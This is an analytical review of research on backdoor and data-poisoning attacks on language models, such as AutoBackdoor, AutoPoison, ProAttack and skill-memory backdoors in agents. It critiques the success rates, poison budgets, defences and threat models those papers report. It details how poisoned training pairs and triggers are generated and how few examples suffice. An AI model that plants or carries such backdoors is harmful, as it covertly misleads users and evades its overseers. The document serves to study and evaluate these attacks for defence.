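Shu and colleagues suggest that machine-written answers are easier to teach because they are already close to what a language model would produce. Their perplexity figures, which measure how improbable a text is according to a language model, fit this explanation. Perplexity was 3.90 for the original answers, 4.86 for AutoPoison's and 7.38 for the mechanical ones. But the mechanical method also drops a phrase at random into a sentence, where it often makes no sense, and that alone could weaken the attack.

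The comparison for refusals is less useful because the researchers counted only refusals that gave a reason. Their hand-made data repeated one stock refusal with no specific reason, so a model trained on it could refuse often and still score badly. Its score did fall as the share of poisoned data rose.

The attack did not depend on a particular writing model or brand. Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller open-weight model, wrote answers that worked about as well as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo. An invented brand name had a stronger effect than McDonald's. The choice of victim model mattered more. When 5% of the data or less was poisoned, Llama-2-7B was more robust than two older models of similar size.

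AutoPoison does not check the answers. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the writing model may not always follow the extra instruction and suggest that a stronger attack could filter its output.

### AutoBackdoor

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that surveyed fine-tuning security) added such a check and automated more of the work around it. It uses an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in several steps, building on its own earlier outputs and sometimes using external tools. Here the attacker uses the agent as a tool, whereas earlier studies had mostly treated agents as the victims of backdoors.

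A person supplies a topic, a target behaviour and a general type of trigger. The pipeline then has three stages:

1. The agent gathers background on the topic and proposes a trigger phrase that suits it.
2. The agent writes requests that contain the trigger, along with answers that show the target behaviour. A review step, which can use the same model, passes each pair, returns it for revision or discards it. A pair goes through at most three rounds.
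3. The agent launches fine-tuning on the clean and poisoned examples together.

With $\ell$ for the training loss on one example, the third stage minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in C} \ell(x, y;\,\theta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in S} \ell(x, y;\,\theta).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning on $C \cup S$. A higher value makes each poisoned example count for more, but only whoever runs the training can set $\lambda$. The full pipeline therefore suits an attacker who publishes a tuned model. Someone who contributes data to another party's training run could use only the first two stages.

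The agent made fewer decisions in Li and colleagues' experiments than their description of the system as fully automated implies. It can in principle set the learning rate and the number of epochs, but the main comparisons used one fixed configuration. In the tests on biased recommendations, the triggers it proposed were names of product categories, such as "fast food", "electric car" and "coffee shop". A person looking for a topic trigger would probably have picked the same ones.

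The type of agent made little difference. With 200 poisoned examples on LLaMA-3.1-8B, three agent designs gave success rates between 88.9% and 91.4%. The review's contribution is harder to judge, because the paper reports no results without it. The paper's algorithm also gives a simpler review than its description does, because it adds a revised pair to the poison set without checking the pair again.

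### Biased recommendations and false claims

In the first test, a biased recommendation, the attacker wants the model to mention McDonald's whenever a request contains the words "fast food". In the second, the attacker wants the model to claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company when someone asks about AI companies. Li and colleagues mixed 10 to 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones from Alpaca. They gave each tuned model about 50 triggered requests and checked whether the target appeared in the answers. They used a GPT-based judge for unclear cases.

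| Test and victim model | 10 poisoned examples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 61% | 66% | 89% | 96% |
| Recommendation, Mistral-7B | 46% | 74% | 93% | 94% |
| Recommendation, Qwen-2.5-7B | 31% | 63% | 82% | 95% |
| False claim, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| False claim, Mistral-7B | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False claim, Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 23% | 44% | 63% |

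McDonald's is a common answer to questions about fast food, so the recommendation figures should be compared with a baseline. A clean LLaMA model gave the attacker's answer 33% of the time for this trigger, and 26% to 36% of the time across five pairs of category and brand. These rates probably reflect how well known each brand is. Li and colleagues call them no better than random guessing, but there is no fixed list of brands to guess from.

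With 200 examples, the backdoor's success rate is far above this baseline on all three models. With ten, the 61% on LLaMA is a clear increase, but the 31% on Qwen may not be an increase if a clean Qwen model behaves like a clean LLaMA one.

The false claim is a cleaner test, since an ordinary model is unlikely to list McDonald's among AI companies. The success rate on this test depended heavily on the victim model. With 100 poisoned examples, it was 100% on Mistral and 44% on Qwen. Li and colleagues claim success rates above 90% with 200 poisoned examples, but the rate on Qwen in this test was 63%.

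Neither test measured a false-trigger rate. The researchers measured clean utility with GPT-4's ratings of answers to general questions, which stayed at about 7 out of 10, so the models still worked as assistants. But a model that brought up McDonald's in every conversation about food, with or without the trigger phrase, could get the same rating. Contrast instructions like those of Yan and colleagues would have distinguished such a model from one that did so only when the trigger was present.

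Li and colleagues also ran the pipeline on medical misinformation, financial fraud and political bias. With 200 poisoned examples, the success rate was about 98% or 99% on each.

### Manipulated peer review

Results were much weaker on a more demanding task. Li and colleagues collected 2,247 papers and their reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write reviews. The trigger was a sentence or a paragraph placed in the submitted paper. The target behaviour was to recommend "strong accept" regardless of the paper's quality.

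The attack worked best when the model trained first on clean reviews and then on data that included the poison. With the one-sentence trigger, the success rate was 8% with a tenth of the data poisoned, 21% with three tenths and 56% with half. The longer trigger's highest success rate was 51%. An attacker who can corrupt half of the training data has much more control over it than an ordinary contributor, so these rates are weak evidence of what a few bad examples could do.

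The attack did worse when the model learned to review from the mixed data in a single stage. Li and colleagues call its success negligible and report it as "below 0.23" even with half the data poisoned. They give the utility scores beside it as fractions of one, so this probably means up to 23%, which is low but well above zero. The single-stage models were also poor reviewers, agreeing with GPT-4o's reviews in 21% to 52% of cases, compared with 65% to 85% for models trained in two stages.

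The researchers conclude that a model cannot learn a backdoor until it has learned the underlying task. This is plausible, but the order of training could also explain their result. The two-stage models trained on the poisoned data last, so no long run of clean training followed that could weaken the backdoor.

Li and colleagues also suggest that success was lower than in the other tests because papers are long, which dilutes the trigger's influence. If that were the main reason, a longer trigger should help, but the paragraph trigger did slightly worse than the sentence trigger.

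### Commercial models and cost

Li and colleagues repeated the recommendation test on two of OpenAI's proprietary models. For GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was 47% with ten poisoned examples, 98% with 100 and 99% with 200. They tested GPT-4o only with 200 poisoned examples and reported a rate of 99.85%. With 50 test prompts, each prompt changes the rate by two percentage points, so that figure must be an average over several runs or come from a larger test set.

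In these attacks, the agent produced only the trigger and the examples, and the researchers uploaded the data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service by hand. They gave no rates for the clean versions of these models. If the clean GPT-4o-mini names McDonald's about as often as the clean LLaMA model did, the ten examples raised the rate by about 14 points.

The pipeline is very cheap. With 100 poisoned examples and LLaMA-3.1-8B as the victim, the researchers put the total cost at $0.32, of which $0.30 was for the GPU and $0.02 for calls to GPT-4o-mini. A run took about 21 minutes on average: 4 for the trigger, 12 for the data and 5.5 for fine-tuning. Writing and reviewing the data used 20,000 to 22,000 tokens, or a little over 200 for each finished pair. That leaves little room for repeated revision, so most pairs probably passed review quickly.

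That price covers one attempt, without testing the result. The search that Muhamed and colleagues priced at $75 to $150 costs roughly 230 to 470 times as much because it tests many poison sets.

### Generating data and searching for a strong set

Li and colleagues call their pipeline a closed loop and contrast it with earlier methods that lacked feedback, but its feedback concerns only the text. Their algorithm fine-tunes the model once, after the agent has finished writing, and then returns it. They measure attack success only in the evaluation, on separate prompts. The agent receives no measured results, so a failed backdoor would not lead it to change the trigger or rewrite the examples.

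This makes AutoBackdoor a generator of plausible data rather than a search for a strong poison set. Write $z_i$ for a poisoned pair, $q$ for the review's verdict, $\mathcal{Q}$ for the sets an attacker considers and $R$ for measured attack success. The two approaches then have different goals:

$$\text{generation: } S = \{z_1, \dots, z_k\} \text{ with every } q(z_i) = \text{pass}; \qquad \text{search: } S = \arg\max_{S' \in \mathcal{Q}} R(S').$$

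The review can still remove pairs that would teach the model nothing because the answer lacks the target behaviour. But it judges each pair separately, so, like pointwise scoring, it can miss gaps in the dataset as a whole. Suppose an agent writes 100 requests about fast food and all of them ask where to get a quick dinner. Each pair could pass, yet the model might not show the behaviour when a user asks about the history of fast food. An oracle query with varied test prompts would reveal the problem, but another round of review might not.

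Muhamed and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly on SmolLM-360M. Candidates that a language model wrote without guidance from a scorer performed worse than random Alpaca examples at the same oracle budget. They suggest that the natural variety of the Alpaca instructions may explain this. They also used TRAK to choose among machine-written examples, with a penalty for similarity. The chosen sets had high TRAK scores but low success rates.

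The results changed when a language model received measured outcomes as rewards. The reinforcement-learning experiment that reached 74% used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight assistant, to write the examples.

These experiments used only two poisoned examples, whereas AutoBackdoor got its best results with 100 or 200. The larger number is probably why AutoBackdoor could succeed without a search.

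A language model can also propose changes within a search. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to attack agents that write lessons from past tasks into "skills" for later use. The backdoor is a rule in these skills, so the model's weights do not change. The attacker can only submit poisoned tasks and must get the agent to write the rule itself. In the basic version, a language model rewrites the tasks, tests them on a substitute agent and uses the measured success to guide the next rewrite.

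This loop averaged only 28.8% success across eight combinations of dataset and agent framework, and scored zero in three. A failed attack gave the optimiser little guidance because it could mean that the agent never wrote the rule, never loaded the skill containing it, or loaded the skill but did not follow the rule. Rewrites could also undo earlier progress. In one run, success fell from 53% to zero in a single round and never recovered.

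Lin and colleagues therefore built BadEvolve, which measures how far each attack gets, reverses changes that do not help, and records them to avoid repeating them. They report that it substantially outperforms the simpler methods.

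## Automated and hand-designed backdoors compared

Papers on automated backdoors usually present them as an improvement on hand-designed ones. To test that claim, a researcher has to define "improvement" and compare two attacks that differ only in how the attacker made the poison.

### What a fair comparison requires

Attack success depends on more than the quality of the poisoned examples. With 100 of them, for instance, AutoBackdoor's false-claim attack succeeded every time on Mistral-7B but less than half the time on Qwen-2.5-7B. Two attacks can be compared only if they use the same victim model, clean data, target behaviour and poison budget.

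Automated and hand-designed attacks also need the same number of fine-tuning runs for a fair comparison, because every extra run is another chance to find a strong poison set. With equal numbers of runs, SAILS's average lead was 21 points rather than 30.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that detect malicious prompts, adds poisoned examples to the clean ones instead of replacing some of them, so the amount of clean data stays constant as the number of poisoned examples grows. If 200 poisoned examples replaced clean ones in a set of 1,000, the model would also lose a fifth of its clean training data, and either change could explain a drop in its performance on ordinary tasks.

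Even with all of this fixed, one attack can be better than another in at least four ways. It may succeed more often, need fewer examples, leave less conspicuous data, or be harder to remove from the tuned model. An attacker who contributes data will care most about keeping the poison set small and inconspicuous, while one who publishes a finished model will care most about making the backdoor hard to remove.

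Concealing the trigger can make a backdoor less effective. Wallace and colleagues optimised poisoned film reviews that never mentioned the trigger, but an attack using 50 of them succeeded only about half as often as one using 50 crude reviews that did mention it.

### Success rates and poison budgets

Li and colleagues met most of these conditions when they compared AutoBackdoor, their agent pipeline, with four hand-designed attacks. All five attacks used the same clean data, target and training settings, with poison budgets of 10 to 200 examples.

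Two of the hand-designed attacks follow BadNets and insert one nonsense word into each request, one at a random position and the other always in the same place. Another uses several short triggers, any of which activates the backdoor alone. The remaining attack is called virtual prompt injection, but it differs from the attack Yan and colleagues published under that name, which was triggered by a topic. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a paper on defending models against poisoned adapters, includes a baseline with the same name and describes it as a fixed phrase about discussing OpenAI at the start of every request.

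The table gives the success rates with 100 poisoned examples. The last column is the average over all 24 combinations of two tests, three models and four poison budgets.

| Attack | Recommendation, LLaMA-3.1 | Recommendation, Mistral | Recommendation, Qwen-2.5 | False claim, LLaMA-3.1 | False claim, Mistral | False claim, Qwen-2.5 | All 24 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word, random position | 77% | 90% | 84% | 97% | 96% | 53% | 72% |
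| Nonsense word, fixed position | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 80% |
| Fixed phrase | 94% | 96% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 47% | 74% |
| Several short triggers | 86% | 86% | 85% | 99% | 96% | 49% | 70% |
| AutoBackdoor | 89% | 93% | 82% | 95% | 100% | 44% | 71% |

AutoBackdoor ranks fourth of the five on average, though it is close to all but the leader. It had the highest success rate in two of the 24 settings and tied for the highest in two more. On LLaMA-3.1, its recommendation backdoor reached 88.95% with 100 examples, compared with 98.28% for the nonsense word in a fixed position.

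The paper's text is more favourable to AutoBackdoor than its tables are. Li and colleagues write that on Qwen-2.5, with 100 examples of the false claim, their method outperformed the fixed phrase and the multiple triggers, but their figures are 43.73% for AutoBackdoor, 46.86% for the phrase and 48.67% for the multiple triggers. They also write that AutoBackdoor surpassed every rival on LLaMA-3.1 with only ten examples of the recommendation. AutoBackdoor scored 60.67% in that test, and the closest rival scored 60.33%.

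Differences this small mean little in either direction. If two attacks have true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the researchers test each on $n$ prompts, the measured gap between them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With 50 prompts, the difference between two rates near 45% has a standard error of about 10 points, so AutoBackdoor's apparent loss on Qwen-2.5 could easily be chance. For rates of 88.95% and 98.28%, the standard error is about 5 points, so the 9-point gap is more likely to be real. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty that the tables leave out.

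AutoBackdoor did not need fewer examples either. With 80% as the threshold for a reliable backdoor, the nonsense word in a fixed position needed no more examples than AutoBackdoor in any of the six combinations of test and model. In the false-claim test on Qwen-2.5, the nonsense word reached 80% with 100 examples, while AutoBackdoor never reached it.

AutoBackdoor had the highest clean utility in all 24 settings, but the margins were only a few tenths of a point on GPT-4's ten-point scale. Li and colleagues give no rating for a model trained without poisoned data.

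The examples that Li and colleagues print for the recommendation test reveal a problem with the comparison. All five attacks used requests about fast food. One AutoBackdoor request and one hand-designed request are the same question about a quick meal, except that the hand-designed version includes the nonsense word. A model trained on the hand-designed version could learn to ignore the nonsense word and mention McDonald's whenever fast food comes up, and its measured success rate would be just as high. Asking the tuned model about fast food without the word would have shown whether this happened, but the researchers report no such test.

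The attacks therefore differ both in how the attacker produced the data and in whether the trigger includes an added marker. The marker gives the model a more distinctive cue to learn, which may be why the nonsense word in a fixed position did best. An experiment could isolate the value of automation by having a person and an agent each choose a topic trigger and prepare the same number of requests for it.

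### How conspicuous the prompts are

AutoBackdoor's clear advantage is that its prompts look less suspicious. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether requests looked tampered with, it flagged nearly all of those with the nonsense word, 40% to 70% of those from the other two hand-designed attacks, and 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's. GPT-4 also rated requests from 1 to 5, where 5 means no obvious trace of a trigger. AutoBackdoor scored 5.00 in all 24 settings, while the hand-designed attacks scored between about 2 and 3.7.

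Part of the gap in ratings may come from the instructions to the judge. The scoring rubric gives the nonsense word used in the hand-designed attacks as an example of an odd token, and a defender would not normally know that word in advance. GPT-4 would probably have flagged a meaningless word anyway, so the gap would probably exist without the hint, though it might be smaller.

The low detection rate for AutoBackdoor is harder to interpret. An ordinary question about fast food, with no added text, contains nothing for a judge to find. Li and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4 flagged clean requests. If it also flagged 5% of those, its rate for AutoBackdoor would be little more than a false-alarm rate. Yan and colleagues' original hand-designed attack also used unmodified requests on a chosen topic, so it would presumably have done about as well on this test.

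The evaluation is also somewhat circular. AutoBackdoor's review step had already asked a language model whether each trigger fit naturally into its request, and the evaluation asked another language model almost the same question. A high score confirms that the filter worked by its own standard, but is weaker evidence that other readers would find the triggers natural. In the runs for which Li and colleagues reported costs, the agent used GPT-4o-mini, which comes from the same company as the judge, and models with similar training may well miss the same problems. Li and colleagues describe their triggers as difficult to detect even for human evaluators, but report no test with human readers.

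Following its rubric, the judge also rated only the request in each training example and ignored the answer, where the attack is visible. A request to discuss the economic impact of AI companies is unremarkable, but an answer that names McDonald's as one of them would surprise most readers. A defender who has the dataset can also compare examples. In the largest poison sets, 200 of 1,200 examples concern the same subject and name the same brand, a pattern that nobody can find by checking requests one at a time.

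A language model that checks requests one at a time, without their answers, will therefore probably miss a topic trigger. Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that agent-written triggers evade even strong GPT-based detectors, but a detector that also checks the answers might do much better.

### Whether the backdoor is harder to remove

Li and colleagues also claim that AutoBackdoor's backdoors are more difficult to remove. They tested four defences on LLaMA-3.1 models trained with 200 poisoned examples:

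- further fine-tuning on 200 clean pairs from another public dataset;
- pruning, which sets half of the model's weights to zero;
- CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens while the model writes;
- CROW, which retrains the model so that its internal representations stay consistent from layer to layer.

The table shows the success rate that remained after each defence, with the range for the four hand-designed attacks beside AutoBackdoor's figure.

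| Defence | Recommendation, AutoBackdoor | Recommendation, hand-designed | False claim, AutoBackdoor | False claim, hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 73% | 71–79% | 69% | 74–79% |
| Pruning | 71% | 66–75% | 79% | 73–89% |
| CleanGen | 76% | 67–73% | 90% | 71–96% |
| CROW | 90% | 72–86% | 93% | 64–84% |

AutoBackdoor kept the highest success rate in three of the eight cases and the lowest in one. With five attacks, each would have the highest rate in one or two cases by chance. Averaged over all eight cases, AutoBackdoor kept a success rate of 80%, and the hand-designed attacks kept 74% to 78%. Excluding the cases with the CROW defence, AutoBackdoor's average is 76%, below the 80% for the attack that uses a nonsense word in a random position.

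CROW may be genuinely vulnerable to AutoBackdoor, which was the most successful attack against it in both tests. Li and colleagues suggest that a natural trigger and a natural answer cause no abrupt shift in the model's internal states, so a defence that smooths out such shifts has little to correct. They offer the same explanation for CleanGen, but the evidence fits less well, because the attack that remained most effective against CleanGen in the false-claim test used the least natural trigger, a nonsense word in a random position.

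None of the four defences removed any of the backdoors. The lowest rate in the table, 64% for a hand-designed attack, is still high enough for the backdoor to be usable. Perhaps the more important finding is that these defences, at these settings, fail against old attacks as well as new ones.

Clean fine-tuning worked much better on the peer-review backdoor. Li and colleagues trained the poisoned reviewer for three more epochs on new, clean reviews, and attack success fell to zero at every level of poisoning, including the one where it had been 56%. They suggest that a model discards the backdoor as it relearns a complex skill. A simpler explanation is that the clean reviews covered the same task that the attack had corrupted, while the 200 general-purpose pairs in the other tests may have included hardly any questions about fast food or AI companies. The researchers did not try a hand-designed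 trigger on the reviewing task, so the result can't show whether automation makes a difference there.

### How little a hand-designed attack can need

Some hand-designed attacks work with very few examples. The best-documented is ProAttack, which Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*. It targets text classifiers that receive each text inside a short prompt, such as a question about its sentiment. The attacker, who writes the prompts by hand, gives some training examples of one class a different prompt from all the others. The model learns to associate that prompt with that class, and then assigns the class to any text that arrives with it. This is a *clean-label* attack because every training label stays correct.

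On GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, six poisoned examples gave success rates above 95% on four of five datasets. On the fifth, a set of film reviews called MR, the rate was 64%. The paper's text lists MR among the successes and omits CoLA, a grammar test where the rate was 97%, so the authors probably confused the two.

Six poisoned examples made up 6% to 19% of the training data in these experiments, because the training sets had only 32 to 96 examples. In experiments on full datasets, with 6,920 to 128,000 training examples, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 to 9,000 poisoned ones.

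The results also varied between models. Over four models and five datasets, six examples gave a rate above 95% in ten of the 20 combinations, and the lowest rate was 34%. At least two of the ten look more like broken classifiers than backdoored ones. On one two-class sentiment dataset, XLNet misclassified every triggered text, but its accuracy on clean texts was only 56%, compared with 76% without poison. A classifier that assigned the attacker's chosen class to almost every text would produce similar figures.

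ProAttack's trigger is also imprecise. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) points out that part of the trigger prompt, or a prompt with a similar pattern, can also activate the backdoor. An attack paper's table of success rates would not reveal this, because finding it requires testing prompts that nearly match the trigger.

Hand-designed attacks can resist removal too. Zhao and colleagues tested ProAttack on BERT, an older and smaller language model, against a defence that rewrites each input in a fixed sentence structure. On the sentiment dataset, the defence cut the attack's success from 100% to 41%, but lowered accuracy on clean texts from 92% to 75%. On a dataset of offensive tweets, the attack's success stayed at 99%.

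A later study by Zhao's team proposes LoRA as a defence, according to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*. Restricting fine-tuning to a low rank substantially reduced ProAttack's success, though Zhao cautions that the right rank depends on the task. LoRA doesn't generally offer this protection. Wen and colleagues' length trigger worked perfectly at ranks 8 to 32, and Li and colleagues used LoRA for the AutoBackdoor runs whose cost they measured. The difference may arise because ProAttack's poisoned examples are correctly labelled. A model can classify them properly without learning the trigger, so a low-rank update may never pick it up, whereas a model can't fit a wrong or slanted answer without learning something about when to give it.

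In a widely reported experiment from July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, used ten examples to fine-tune an open-weight model to write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Digital Trends reported that this cost under $100 and took roughly an hour. In an earlier, milder test, she trained a model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

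The evidence for this case is much thinner than for ProAttack. Digital Trends bases its account on one from The Register, a technology news site. Dir.bg's Bulgarian report, *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* ("Poisoning open AI models costs under $100"), also cites The Register and quotes a social media post in which Paxton-Fear wrote that she had made a real backdoor. Digital Trends reports that the model "reliably" produced vulnerable code, but it gives no success rate, model name or test for false triggers, and doesn't mention a trigger. If the model wrote flawed code for everyone, this would be ordinary data poisoning rather than a backdoor in the sense used for AutoBackdoor and ProAttack.

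One run of AutoBackdoor's pipeline costs about 32 cents, so price is not a reason to prefer hand design. The number of examples is more relevant. With ten examples, AutoBackdoor's success rates ranged from 13% to 61%, but there is no rate for Paxton-Fear's model, so it is unknown which attack did better.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by a researcher at the security company AISLE, describes a clearer example of a conditional backdoor. The researcher fine-tuned five open-weight models of different designs, using a single LoRA adapter for each. When asked to modify a Linux kernel file, the models included the malicious addition in every output, and they behaved normally on every other task in the test. These results are AISLE's own account of its work. The attacker here controls the whole training run, so the number of examples matters less than it would to someone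 who only contributed data.

### Where automation helps

Automation helps most when the attacker can add only a few examples but can test many sets of them on the victim model, as Muhamed and colleagues did with SAILS on Kimi-K2.5. It helps much less when the attacker doesn't know the victim model.

Hand design is usually enough when an attacker can plant 100 examples. With that many, the nonsense word in a fixed position averaged 96% across Li and colleagues' six combinations of test and model, compared with 84% for AutoBackdoor. An attacker who wants to avoid an odd word can choose a topic by hand as the trigger, as Yan and colleagues did, or a length, as Wen and colleagues did with 90 examples.

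AutoBackdoor's remaining advantage is that it saves work. Li and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for needing extensive human effort, but measured only their pipeline's running time and cost, not the hours a person would have spent. Virtual prompt injection already used a language model for the writing, so AutoBackdoor mainly saves a person from choosing the trigger phrase, which takes little time. The saving would be larger for someone who wanted backdoors on many subjects. Li and colleagues had the agent produce triggers for five brands, and each backdoor succeeded more than 91% of the time with 200 examples.

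## What automation changes for the threat

Automation can make a backdoor stronger, but only under some conditions and for some attackers. Whether it also makes a successful attack on a real system more likely is a separate question. The argument that it does needs five claims:

1. Attackers can get poisoned examples into other people's fine-tuning data, or get other people to use a model they have tuned.
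2. The number of poisoned examples they can add limits what they achieve.
3. They can rehearse on the victim's model or a similar one.
4. Automation lowers the cost of an attack or the skill it takes.
5. Existing defences do not already cancel the gain.

A rough formula shows where automation enters. Suppose attackers make $N$ attempts. Let $a$ be the chance that an attempt reaches a victim, $r$ the chance that the backdoor then works well enough to use, and $d$ the chance that someone finds it before it does harm. The expected number of working backdoors that nobody catches in time is

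$$N \cdot a \cdot r \cdot (1-d).$$

Searching for a strong poison set raises $r$, while automating data writing raises $N$. With made-up values of $N = 100$ attempts, $a = 0.05$, $r = 0.2$ and $d = 0.5$, the formula gives 0.5 backdoors. Raising either $r$ to 0.8 or $N$ to 400 gives two. If $a$ is close to zero or $d$ is close to one, neither kind of automation adds many backdoors.

### Reaching the data or the model

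Microsoft published two accounts of backdoored AI agents in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026), the one closer to fine-tuning attacks, is about coding agents. It discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. Although Microsoft files the post under threat intelligence as well as research, the post's summary names no victim. The summary supports the claim that such attacks are feasible but does not establish that criminals have carried one out.

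The other account is clearly a demonstration. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a technique called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the researchers repurposed neurons that rarely activate, so that a trigger such as a change of date makes the agent output an attacker's command. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but that statement covers only weight editing, not poisoned datasets.

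Lazarus also shows why access to a model does not by itself make automated poisoning important. Someone who has broken into the account, pipeline or storage system that holds the model's weights can edit them directly, without poisoned examples.

Attackers do reach the software around AI models. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports a real attack from 17 November. Someone published two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building agents, which has about 190,000 downloads a month. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if the developer never used the package, and copied passwords and access tokens, including those for Hugging Face. The attacker uploaded the second version after the package index had quarantined the first.

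This was ordinary credential theft, not data poisoning. But a stolen Hugging Face token with write access could let a thief alter a dataset or model that the token's owner has published. Users would then download the poisoned version from a source they already trust, which gives the thief an advantage over an attacker who uploads an unknown dataset from a new account.

This evidence can fairly be called thin, since it consists of one real attack on related software, one demonstration and one discussion of what poisoned data can do. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, made a similar complaint about Lazarus in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, saying that its framing "gets ahead of the evidence". The usual reply, that few known cases should be expected because a good backdoor stays hidden, is true but does not show that attacks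 are happening, since it would be equally true if there were none.

The research literature cannot settle the matter either. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues find that current papers most often assume attackers add malicious examples to the training data. Because this finding describes what researchers study, it can't be used to determine $a$.

Whatever the value is, automation probably changes it only a little, because a person can write natural examples too.

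### How many examples an attacker needs

A contributor who could add any number of poisoned examples would usually succeed even with a carelessly designed attack. How much automation adds to the threat therefore depends on how many examples an attack needs and how many a contributor can add.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that an attack may need few poisoned examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, found that larger models learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily than smaller ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, mostly covers pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but reports that the number is also nearly constant in fine-tuning.

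Diluting suspect data with a large clean dataset would protect a developer well if a backdoor requires a fixed share of poisoned examples, but hardly at all if it requires a fixed number. Suppose ten poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor among 1,000 clean ones. With 100,000 clean examples, an attacker who needs a fixed share of about 1% would need about 1,000 poisoned ones. An attacker who needs a fixed number would still need only ten, or about 0.01% of the data.

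Muhamed and colleagues cite both studies to explain why two poisoned examples were enough on Kimi-K2.5. Their own results are consistent with that explanation. With 200 clean examples, random sets of two poisoned examples succeeded 16% of the time on average on the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5, while sets of four averaged 4% on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. But the experiments differed in more than model size, because the Kimi model was trained through a commercial interface with its own settings.

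Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough. Doubling the clean data removed all three LLaMA backdoors under full-batch training. However, the poison budgets for these backdoors were close to the smallest that worked, and a rule that holds approximately over a wide range can still fail near that minimum.

Attack success also does not rise steadily with model size. Li and colleagues ran several published attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model. A backdoor that transfers between languages failed entirely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier work had reported nearly perfect results on larger models. Some weight-editing attacks that had worked on older models were much less effective on recent ones.

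Needing only a low, constant number of poisoned examples makes poisoning easier, which raises the threat. But automation may matter less as a result, because attackers may be able to add all the examples they need without any search. Yan and colleagues, for example, slanted a model's answers about Joe Biden with 52 poisoned pairs among 52,000, and they did not rank or select the poisoned pairs.

Let $k_{\text{random}}$ be the number of examples that a randomly chosen poison set needs to work, and $k_{\text{search}}$ the smaller number that a well-chosen set needs. Search turns failure into success only for an attacker whose poison budget $k$ satisfies

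$$k_{\text{search}} \le k < k_{\text{random}}.$$

Below this range nothing works, and above it a random set is good enough. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used small budgets that fall inside the range. Their main comparisons use only one budget for each version of a backdoor, so the width of the range is unclear. A range of four to eight examples would apply to few real attackers, while a range of four to a hundred would apply to many.

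### A publisher and a contributor

Suppose two people want to plant the same backdoor. One tunes a model privately and publishes it, while the other can add ten examples to a dataset that a company will use to tune its own model.

The publisher controls all of the data. If ten poisoned examples are too few, the publisher can add 200, repeat them, or train for longer. A simple hand-designed trigger with 100 examples averaged 96% in the AutoBackdoor experiments, so choosing better examples could add at most four percentage points. The publisher would do better to spend the money on making the backdoor survive later fine-tuning, or on persuading people to download the model.

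The contributor has no such options. The nearest measurement comes from the full-scale date-phrase backdoor, where nine examples succeeded 20% of the time on average when chosen at random and 80% when chosen by SAILS. Selection could therefore determine whether the contributor's attack works at all.

These figures come from experiments with different target behaviours, so the gap between four points and sixty is only a rough guide. Still, it seems safe to conclude that attackers gain more from choosing examples well when they can add fewer of them.

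Some contributors can poison many examples. Anyone who releases a whole dataset on a public hub can poison as much of it as they like, and a paid annotator may write thousands of pairs. The need to stay unnoticed may limit both of them more than any rule does, because a dataset with 5% slanted answers on one subject is easier to spot than one with ten such answers. How much they can poison then depends on how closely the victim inspects the data. Stricter inspection pushes attackers towards small poison sets, where search helps most.

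### Rehearsing on the victim

Each oracle query in a search such as SAILS uses the victim's model, clean data and training settings, so an attacker needs all three to rehearse the attack faithfully.

This creates a difficulty for the argument, because the attackers who can rehearse most easily tend to be those who gain least:

| Attacker | Poisoned examples available | Can test on the victim model | Likely gain from search |
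|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a tuned model | No fixed limit | Yes | Small |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | No fixed limit, unless the provider screens uploads | Yes | Small, or larger if screening forces the number down |
| Contributor who knows the base model and most of the data | Few | On a close copy | Large |
| Contributor who knows neither | Few | No | Small and unreliable |

Contributors who know nothing about the victim must rely on a set chosen on one model working on another. This transfer was weak. SAILS sets beat random ones in only 16 of 27 comparisons.

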